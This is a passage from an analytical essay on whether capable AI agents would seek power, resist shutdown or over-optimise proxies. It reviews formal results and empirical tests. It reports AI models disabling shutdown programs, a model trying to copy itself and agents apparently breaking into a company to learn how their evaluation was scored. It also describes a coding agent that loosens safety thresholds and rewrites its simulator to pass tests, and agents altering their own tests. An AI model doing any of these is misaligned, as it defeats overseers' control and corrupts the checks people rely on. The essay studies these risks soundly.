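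Staying on has an advantage only because the agent can later choose among the nine outcomes. If chance picked the outcome instead, the agent would compare shutdown's reward with the average of the nine, and shutdown would be better half the time. The advantage also disappears for an agent that cares only about its next reward, because staying on first takes it to a single state, where it makes its choice.

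Turner and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't depend on how we draw the rewards. They take any reward function and reassign its numbers to the states in every possible way. If the ten outcomes have different rewards, there are 3,628,800 ways to arrange those rewards, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 362,880 of them, or one in ten. They call an action better for "most" reward functions if, whatever numbers we start with, it is better than the alternative in at least as many arrangements as it is worse. This general guarantee is much weaker than the nine in ten of the workshop example.

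One of their two main results is about keeping options open. Suppose we can relabel the states so that everything the agent could do after accepting an offer matches part of what it could do after declining. Declining then tends to give the agent more power and to be the better action, at any discount factor. Few environments have such exact symmetry. Even the workshop example lacks it, because shutdown begins at once while the other nine outcomes take an extra step.

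The other main result covers many more environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. These agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment contains more lasting outcomes. Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a player who turns away can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Turning away is therefore better for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

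Seeking power isn't always best, even on this definition. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two roads, one leading to three lasting outcomes and the other to only two of those three. When rewards are uniformly random, the first road gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but taking it is best only a third of the time. The rest of the time, the second road reaches the best outcome more directly.

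The definition also includes power that agents can't use. In principle, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers will win. Turner and colleagues imagine a place with an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead to otherwise unreachable outcomes. An agent with perfect knowledge would usually want to go there, but one that learns by trial and error would almost never find those two actions. The second agent would have more usable power where there are fewer outcomes but they are easier to reach. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems to a wide range of agents that don't choose optimally, as long as changing an agent's parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another. But the result still counts parameter settings, much as the earlier theorems count reward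 functions.

The theorems support the usefulness claim in environments with the required structure, but they support the pursuit claim only if real agents' goals resemble a random draw from the possible arrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. They conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Keeping options open can also make an agent more careful. For example, a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

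### Dreamland

Thorstad tests this way of counting by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose the owner of the workshop offers the agent a Dreamland with 90 states in place of shutdown. Dreamland then contains 90 of the 99 lasting outcomes, so if we draw all the rewards independently, the best outcome is there in 10 cases out of 11. We should now expect most agents to go to Dreamland and stay there, by the same reasoning that led us to expect them to resist shutdown.

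If a defender of the theorems accepts this conclusion, designers could easily keep most agents harmless by giving them a large enough Dreamland. A defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice the 90 states are nearly the same and value them alike. If they all have the same reward, Dreamland counts as a single outcome again, and the agent prefers it in one case in ten. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If replacing one state with 90 makes no difference to the agent, we can't learn much about its behaviour from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

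The defender can still argue for counting only differences the agent might care about. If the 90 states fall into ten kinds and the agent cares only about the kind, Dreamland is best in 10 cases out of 19. An agent trained to run a storeroom probably cares about differences in stock, and Dreamland may contain none. That would give the agent a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. This answer seems reasonable, but it depends on what training has made the agent care about, which the theorems leave out.

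Thorstad objects to the counting for another reason. An agent acts on the values it has, so rearranged versions of those values matter only if it could easily have had them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber. If the list also included the many other ways to harm her, most rearrangements would favour a crime. But Thorstad's upbringing didn't give him random values, and adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent system with imperfect training could likewise learn, reliably enough, that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

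That last step is a prediction about training, and neither Thorstad's example nor the count shows whether it is correct. His criticism of what the theorems leave out is more convincing. An agent that seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could be to save the whales. The catastrophe claim requires goals whose pursuit would disempower people, and the theorems don't show that agents will have such goals.

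*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues from premises about persistence, rather than by counting goals, that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. This avoids the dispute over which goals are likely, but the paper acknowledges that the size of the effect is an open question. The disadvantage could exist for every goal and still be too small to change what most agents do.

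### Resources in a region the agent ignores

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a model to examine the suggestion, sometimes made, that a powerful AI with no interest in humans would leave them alone. The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in one of a finite number of states. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each, choosing from the actions those resources allow. Actions may use up or produce resources, which include technology as well as energy and matter. The agent follows the plan with the highest total utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.

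The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to all of that region's possible states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for such a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and returns everything it uses. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but later return it. If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best overall plans, at least one best plan extracts resources from the region. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region.

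A little concern for the region doesn't change this. Suppose the workshop agent can make 1,000 paperclips with its own wire, or 1,500 if it also takes wire from the workshop next door. If the condition of the other workshop makes a difference worth at most 400 clips to the agent, all of its best plans take the wire. If the difference could be worth 600 clips, the theorem no longer applies and the agent might leave the wire alone.

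Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or permanently burned. The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a bit and spends one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though some regions may count for more than others. Suppose region A contains four bits that the agent doesn't care about, and region B contains four 0s that it cares about. The agent burns all four bits in A and uses the energy to turn every bit in B into a 1.

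If the agent does care about region A, it will still change it, turning bits into 1s or burning them for energy until at most one 0 remains. People in region A who wanted to keep the pattern 0101 would lose it, because that pattern needs two 0s.

Some earlier writers had argued that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals. In this model, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than taking their resources would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reply to the suggestion that an AI would ignore the Earth because there is far more energy in space. Each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly a hundred million joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. To show that the agent would leave this energy alone, one would have to show that taking it would lose the agent more than it gained, however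 much energy there is elsewhere.

Within the model, this supports the pursuit claim without assuming that goals are chosen at random. It could also support the catastrophe claim if the agent is strong enough to take what people need. But both conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions that the agent knows the consequences of every plan, finds the best one and always has a use for extra resources. The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so it can represent self-preservation only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that limited agents might not find the plans that an ideal maximiser would follow. They see two ways to avoid the danger: building agents that aren't maximisers of this kind, or giving them goals that include the right treatment of people.

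### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what we could predict if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents her desires by a utility function over possible worlds. He assumes that we expect every world to have the same utility, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that value, and that learning one world's utility tells us nothing about the others. He describes the worlds in enough detail to include which action Sia takes, because she might care about the action itself. If she wants to calculate digits of π, for example, she may not want to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms.

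In a one-off choice between any two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one protects her life and the other ends it. With three or more options, she is biased towards actions that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results. An action with one certain result scores 1, and a fair coin toss scores √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71.

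Suppose Sia can choose a certain result or either of two coin tosses, and our uncertainty about how much she desires each world follows the same bell-shaped curve. The expected utility of the certain result varies more across her possible desires, because a coin toss averages the utilities of two results. The certain result is therefore more likely than either coin toss to be the best of the three options, and also more likely to be the worst. It is best in about 37 per cent of cases, compared with about 32 per cent for each coin toss.

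This bias doesn't match Bostrom's list of instrumental goals very well. If Sia is highly disruptive, staying alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. Improving her mind may also leave more to chance, since she can't be sure what a more intelligent version of herself would choose.

Gallow finds two further biases, one towards preserving an agent's desires and one towards options that give the agent more choices later. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, which would count against the first bias. The workshop agent that faces shutdown is an example of the second. Gallow distinguishes this bias from one towards survival or power, although they can overlap in particular decisions. More options take longer to consider and might make other people resentful. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that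 disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because fewer agents would be left to interact with.

A penalty for resisting shutdown can quickly outweigh this bias. If the workshop agent has to give up 0.2 units of reward to resist, accepting shutdown becomes best in 30 per cent of cases instead of 10, with the same random rewards as before. If it has to give up 0.5, accepting is best in about 60 per cent. The nine later options are just as useful as before, but far fewer agents have reason to pursue them.

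Gallow concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. He assumes for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are a random sample, but he thinks it reasonable to expect that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to perform it. If so, the random sample is a poor guide to real systems. Training could make dangerous behaviour more or less likely, depending on whether the task rewards survival and control.

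### Why near-absolute power is different

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents will seek power, but he also limits what we can predict from it. He considers an expected-utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function. The generating process has no bias towards particular outcomes, allows utilities in any range, and almost never gives every outcome the same value. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. The table shows how his predictions depend on what makes one range "wider" than another.

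| What greater power means | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps every lottery it could have had and gains others | More likely than not to choose greater power |
| The available lotteries widen in every direction | Almost certain to choose greater power |
| The agent gains lotteries in number, but must swap some outcomes for others | At least as likely to choose greater power as not |
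| The lotteries widen in every direction, but the agent must swap some outcomes for others | More likely than not to choose greater power |

With some idealisation, these results support several items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Money or energy may help it pursue any outcome it likes, so they widen the range of lotteries it can choose from. Tarsney adds that an agent may accept some risk for such an advantage, so the results also apply to choices that have a downside.

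But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, and 11/12 by making a good one more likely. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 gets 1/9 by ruling out a bad outcome, and 3/12 by making the good one more likely. So an agent that values most outcomes highly gains more from being able to avoid the worst one, while an agent that values few highly gains more from being able to make the best one likelier.

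This difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can both avoid bad outcomes and bring about good ones, so for every expected-utility maximiser, absolute power is at least as good as any other situation. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, since small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in their expected utility. But for an agent that lives among others of similar strength, seeking power may be dangerous and mean giving up a quiet life.

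How often resisting shutdown is the best choice depends heavily on the chance of success. Suppose the workshop agent can choose among the nine outcomes if it successfully resists shutdown, but gets an outcome worth 0 if it fails. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, accepting shutdown is best in about 15 per cent of cases. With a 50 per cent chance it is best in 55 per cent, and with a 90 per cent chance it is best in 91 per cent. Many goals that make caution the best choice for a weak agent would therefore make seeking power the best choice for a strong one.

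Tarsney doesn't say that this establishes the catastrophe claim. Future agents' goals may be nothing like a random sample, and training might make the agents reliably averse to power. One agent's power also need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever any other suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open when one agent's pursuit of power would give it a reason to disempower others. But he points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be worrying.

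### What tests on AI systems add

The mathematical results don't establish what goals training produces, but experiments can provide some evidence. Researchers have found small systems that keep pursuing a means to a goal after it stops being useful. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When it was later placed in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is evidence that training can lead a system to pursue something useful, but not quite in the way Bostrom describes, since the extra keys no longer helped with the original goal.

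Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance to shutdown more directly in 2025. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave language models simple maths problems on a computer that the models could control by typing commands. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown program and carried on. In early tests, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt gave no instruction about shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. Later tests covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. The rate of interference varied widely, and reached 97 per cent in one arrangement despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

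Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a less alarming explanation in the same year. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which instruction mattered more. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade's later tests also found that clearer and stronger wording greatly reduced interference, although some models still interfered. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers use to set general rules.

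Both explanations are compatible with a weak form of the pursuit claim, and neither requires the model to value its own survival. A model that disables the shutdown program to finish its problems is like the robot that has to stay on to fetch coffee. To find out whether staying on is only a means or a lasting goal, researchers could announce a shutdown after the last problem, when staying on no longer helps with the task. The tests provide little evidence about the catastrophe claim, because the models had only a short task and tampered with a single program.

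Yufei He and colleagues tested for a broader range of behaviour in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, gives language models tasks and checks their responses for instrumental goals that nobody asked for. They designed it to compare models trained directly by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback, and expected more of these goals from the models trained directly by reinforcement learning. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Copying could be useful for many tasks, so this is relevant to the pursuit claim, but one response to a test scenario is weak evidence of what a model would do over a long period in the real world.

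Thorstad offers some evidence against the catastrophe claim. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. It recognised limits that were not part of its stated goal but, like the models in *Utility Engineering*, it only had to answer a question.

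More recent evidence comes from what agents did outside their tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their evaluation was scored. If so, the agents sought information and access because these helped with an assigned task. That supports the pursuit claim more strongly than an answer to an imagined scenario does, and shows that such behaviour can harm outsiders even when the task is limited. But learning how a test is scored requires far less power than disempowering humanity, so the incident doesn't establish that agents would pursue that much power.

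## When pursuing a goal leads to extremes

Whether maximising leads to extreme behaviour depends on what the agent values and which options it can find. Many systems maximise or minimise something without behaving in extreme ways. A route planner, for example, minimises travel time, and the result is an ordinary drive.

### Spending everything on one good

Suppose an agent has 100 units of money to divide between two goods, spending x on the first and y on the second. If its utility is 1.01x + y, each unit spent on the first good adds slightly more utility than a unit spent on the second, so the agent spends all 100 on the first. Economists call this a corner solution because the best choice lies at the edge of what is possible. A small change to the utility function can reverse the choice. If the designer had written 0.99 instead of 1.01, the agent would have spent everything on the second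 good.

Now suppose its utility is 1.01 log x + log y. The first good has diminishing returns, because an extra unit is worth about 1.01/x, which shrinks as x grows. The agent moves money between the goods until 1.01/x = 1/y, which gives 50.2 units of the first and 49.8 of the second. Changing 1.01 to 0.99 shifts less than one unit from the first good to the second.

Both agents maximise perfectly, but the first neglects one good entirely because the returns in its formula never diminish. Diminishing returns produce balance only among the goods in the formula. The second agent still spends all 100 units, would spend 1,000 if it had them, and gives nothing to any good the designer left out. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the number of paperclips gains very little from the billionth clip, but it will still make that clip if it has no other use for the wire.

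### A goal that can be finished

A designer could instead give the agent a goal it can complete, such as making exactly one million paperclips. Like Bostrom's agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips, this one might never stop. According to a summary by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a sensible reasoner never gives exactly zero probability to having failed, since its cameras or memory may be faulty. He imagines the agent building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have miscounted, and calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion.

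Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million clips and 0 otherwise. After its first count, there is a 1 per cent chance that the number is wrong, and each further check, with any correction it leads to, halves that chance. The first check raises expected utility by 0.005, the second by 0.0025, the third by 0.00125, the fourth by 0.000625 and the fifth by about 0.0003. If each check also uses resources that lower utility by 0.0005, the agent stops after four, but without that penalty it never stops, because every check still raises expected utility slightly.

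If each check lowers the agent's utility by even a millionth of a unit, the agent stops after thirteen checks. But this agent's utility depends only on the number of clips, so using up the town's electricity for a recount doesn't lower its utility unless that somehow endangers the clips.

Designers could make excessive checking work against the agent's goal by giving it more to do. If it also has to make a million clips next year, dismantling the factory to recount this year's clips would put next year's at risk for almost no gain. Designers could also set a deadline. If only the number of clips at midnight matters, nothing the agent does after midnight can change its score, though it may still put great effort into checking at 11 p.m.

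The number of checks is also a poor guide to how extreme each one is. Four recounts with a camera are harmless, but the fourth halving might require a new laboratory. A goal with an end therefore limits how much the agent can gain by continuing, but not how much damage it will do for that gain.

### A target that is nearly right

So far we have assumed that the agent's utility function is what its designers intended. Usually, though, they can only give it a proxy objective. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a warning against relying on a proxy. Marklund and colleagues state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

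This can't be true of every measure. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π and P(π) its proxy score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest proxy score and π* the one with the highest true value. Then

V(π̂) ≥ P(π̂) − ε ≥ P(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest proxy score. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. If the storeroom scanner is never wrong by more than 10 clips, an agent that maximises the scanner's count will leave the shelf at most 20 clips short of the best possible result, however hard it searches.

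The proof needs the limit to hold for every policy, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose the agent has a million possible plans and the scanner is accurate to within 10 clips for all but one. In that one, the agent tapes a sheet of barcodes in front of the scanner, which then counts 10,000 clips on an empty shelf. If no other plan brings in that many clips, this one gets the highest score, and an agent that compares all million plans will choose it. Yet it adds only about 0.01 clips to the average error over all plans, and testers who try 100 plans at random have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

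When an agent searches hard for plans with high scores, the average scoring error is a poor guide to the error in the plan it chooses, because a plan can score high when its score is wrong. Forbidding each bad plan as it is discovered may not help much. The IEET summary describes an example of Bostrom's in which designers tell an AI to make people smile and it paralyses their facial muscles. When they forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

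Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that the default outcome of strong optimisation is plausibly worse than a poor result. Beyond some point, the developer's true utility falls as the proxy rises, possibly without limit. They think nobody can locate this point in advance, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

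The argument for limiting optimisation rests partly on our not knowing enough about how the proxy differs from what people intended to rule out the worst case. That doesn't make the worst case likely, and a limit set without knowing when optimisation becomes harmful could still be too high. The argument better supports increasing optimisation in small steps and measuring the results independently after each one, which works if the damage appears gradually and people can undo it.

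### What the target leaves out

Proxies often go wrong because they omit something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show when an omission is certain to lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so reducing one attribute always allows more of another, and the machine keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible.

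Their example is a system that ranks posts on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7. The designers mention only revenue and quality, and the system raises these together.

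| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the site starts with too little revenue and quality. Further optimisation then erases all of that gain, and true value falls by nearly 2 points while the proxy score rises by its last 0.14 points.

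Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits will be at its lowest possible value. This may be tolerable. In the table, the loss is modest because the omitted attributes stop at zero. A guaranteed disaster requires two conditions:

- For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
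- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

If the first condition holds, utility will end up below any given level, however terrible, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true of every objective that leaves something out and increases with every attribute it includes. If the first condition fails, this outcome is no longer guaranteed, because the machine could maximise some incomplete objective while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

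Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns can meet the first condition. It holds if the benefit from a little more of an attribute, relative to the resources used, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. They also assume that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and that the resources needed for an extra unit never shrink towards zero. The diminishing returns that led to an even split of the 100 units therefore make it dangerous to leave attributes out of the objective, because gains on the included attributes become negligible while losses on the others continue.

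The model excludes cases where an omitted attribute helps increase the proxy. For example, a website that drives away its community will eventually lose advertising revenue. A ranking system that plans far enough ahead would therefore protect the community, even if its objective doesn't include it, until the system found another way to earn the revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. The first is to prevent the machine from changing the attributes its objective omits, so that a suitable proxy rises only when true utility rises. They admit that it is hard to prevent changes to a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is to keep revising the objective so that it lists whichever attributes currently bring the most benefit for the resources used. In the table, these are revenue and quality at first. When all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable and the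 designers should stop. This second remedy requires a machine that doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them revise its objective. However, an agent that judges the future by its present goals has a reason to prevent such revisions.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about human preferences before the agent could safely maximise anything. In their model, a true reward function r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message about r*, which might be code, examples or ratings, without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The agent builds a proxy r̂ from the message, then learns exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected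 proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues judge the result against two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected reward an uninformed policy can achieve, such as that of the untrained robot that falls over. They treat it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. The primordial value is the best expected reward from a fully capable agent that maximises a reward function containing no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot could get its reward from an untrained network that assigns numbers to camera images. The robot might rearrange the world completely to produce images that happen to score well, so Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be much lower than the contemporary value.

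They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two baselines. Depending on the threshold, "catastrophe" can mean anything from ruin to a result slightly worse than leaving the AI switched off.

Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then changes the simulator so the software still passes. If it had edited the code at random, it would probably have caused only minor trouble, since even getting an edit accepted takes skill.

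The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how much the proxy, r̂, reveals about the designer's preferences, r*. It is the number of bits by which knowing r̂ reduces uncertainty about r*. The proxy can't reveal more about the preferences than the message did, so a designer who needs to convey a billion bits must send a message at least a billion bits long.

A simple case shows why the agent may need so much. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, and the agent can reach a different set of outcomes in each. One outcome in 100 is good and has a reward of 1, while the rest have a reward of 0. The agent will take whichever reachable outcome the proxy ranks highest, so the designer needs good outcomes at the top of 1,000 separate lists. Without any information, the top outcome on a list has a 1 per cent chance of being good. To raise this to 50 per cent, the designer needs at least

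0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

for each list, or about 2,330 bits altogether. The expression on the left is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

The main theorem has the same form. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here V̄ is the primordial value, σ̄ is the corresponding standard deviation of the true reward, and D is the divergence calculated above, with V† in place of 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 in place of 0.01. The probability p is the highest average chance of success that a capable agent could have at any single outcome it tried to achieve, where the average is over all the environments it might face. If p is 1/1,000, the designer needs something like a list of 1,000 good outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible. An agent whose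 proxy contains less information than the bound requires will have an expected reward below V†.

For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of records, which is more information than any designer could supply.

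### Testing the assumptions

The theorem alone doesn't imply that the required number of bits is large. At 2.33 bits per list, a billion lists require only about 290 megabytes. The requirement reaches terabytes per list only if good records are so rare that identifying one takes nearly as much information as writing it out. If half of all possible records were good, the designer could identify one with a single bit, however long the records were.

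Most possible records are random noise, so good ones may well be that rare. But good records also share many features, such as a grid that keeps running and logs that match what happened, and a designer could use these to describe many good records at once. The theorem rules this out by assuming that rewards are independent, which means that learning one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.

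Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent can generalise perfectly within known classes of outcomes but not between them. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the chance of reaching the most attainable class. They argue that p may be just as small as before, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

This step matters a great deal because the chance of reaching a class depends on how the chances of its outcomes are related. Suppose a class contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. If they are all possible or impossible together, the agent can reach the class one time in 1,000. If their chances are independent, it can reach at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time, and the factor 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. An agent can probably achieve "the storeroom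 has enough clips and nobody is worse off" in almost any environment. The theorem therefore supports great pessimism if human preferences divide outcomes into many unrelated classes that are each usually out of reach, but much less if a few broad descriptions cover what people want.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. In practice, people mostly give feedback about outcomes they have encountered, which must be attainable, so their feedback should be more useful than the theorem implies. This advantage would shrink as agents became able to produce outcomes that nobody has encountered.

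Another assumption is that the designer specifies the objective once. Marklund and colleagues agree that this is a poor approach. A designer could correct the agent while it works, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such updating would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

Finally, the agent in the theorem maximises its proxy exactly. Maier and colleagues point out that trained models don't do this even for their training objective, because the network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample, and training stops before it reaches the optimum. A real system may therefore be less extreme than a perfect maximiser of the same score. But Maier and colleagues count these gaps as a further danger, because a system can also learn the wrong thing. For example, an image classifier that has learned to associate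 insects with foliage may miss an insect on an unusual background.

### How a little optimisation can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start with the policies that do best without any information and give them all the same probability. Call this distribution P₀. A constrained agent then chooses a new distribution P that maximises

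λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀).

The second term penalises the agent for moving away from P₀, and λ sets how strongly the agent optimises the proxy relative to that penalty. The solution multiplies each policy's original probability by e^(λ × proxy score), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The theorem applies if some of the original policies can turn out better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive λ, gives a higher expected true reward than the contemporary value.

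To see why more pressure can help and then hurt, suppose P₀ contains a million ordinary policies and one dangerous one. Half the ordinary policies have a true value of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, and the proxy scores them all correctly. The dangerous policy has a true value of −1, but the proxy scores it 2.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the dangerous policy | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
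| 5 | 0.2% | 0.54 |
| 8 | 11% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 68% | −0.49 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | −1.00 |

Moderate pressure mainly favours the better half of the ordinary policies, but stronger pressure favours the dangerous policy so heavily that its rarity no longer prevents it from being chosen.

A developer who raised λ from 4 to 5 in this example would see a small improvement and might reasonably raise it again. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a good value of λ, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny. Its proof also uses a proxy constructed specially as a small multiple of the true reward plus unrelated random noise. The proxies developers use may be wrong in more systematic ways, as the website's was.

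### Whether limited computing power protects anyone

Developers already use two of the constraints that Marklund and colleagues recommend. They penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version, and they stop training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. If the penalty is part of what the system maximises, cheaper computing only helps the system find the best policy under that penalty more accurately. But stopping early leaves the objective unchanged, so anyone who can afford more training can remove the limit by continuing.

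The same distinction applies to an agent searching for plans. Suppose it samples at random from a million plans, one of which is the barcode trick. If it has time for 1,000 samples, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the trick. With a million samples the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is above 99.99 per cent. Computing power has to double only ten times to take the agent from a thousand samples to a million, and a search that learns from earlier plans could find the trick much sooner. The agent's criterion ranks the trick highest throughout, and only limited computing power keeps the agent from finding it.

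An agent in this position may also have a reason to remove the limit. If it values every additional clip and its horizon is long enough, a faster computer is worth buying. A ceiling on its utility weakens this incentive. An agent that is already 99.9 per cent certain of reaching the ceiling can gain at most 0.1 percentage points of certainty, so a modest cost is enough to stop it from buying the computer. But if computing power is free, it will still take more, like the agent that never stops counting.

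A delay can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of agents changing the tests for their own code to get better benchmark results. A developer who sees this in a small project can try to fix the training before giving a similar agent access to a grid simulator. The warning is less useful if more capable agents hide their failures or fail in ways that weaker ones never do.

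Some limits on search would last indefinitely. If a harmful plan depends on guessing a random 200-bit password, an agent would need around 10⁶⁰ guesses, more than any foreseeable computer could make. But people often overlook a plan because they would never think to try it, and finding a plan like taping barcodes over a scanner takes very little computing power.

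## Agents that aim for good enough

If agents become dangerous by pursuing a goal to the limit, an obvious remedy is to build agents that stop when a result is good enough. Simon called this "satisficing", but the word now covers at least four ways of choosing, including ordinary maximisation.

### Four meanings of satisficing

Suppose the workshop needs 1,000 clips by Friday, and the agent comes across four suppliers in this order.

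| Supplier | Delivery | Chance of at least 1,000 | Expected delivery | Expected distance from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1,100 with probability 0.95, otherwise none | 95% | 1,045 | 145 |
| D | 990 for certain | 0% | 990 | 10 |
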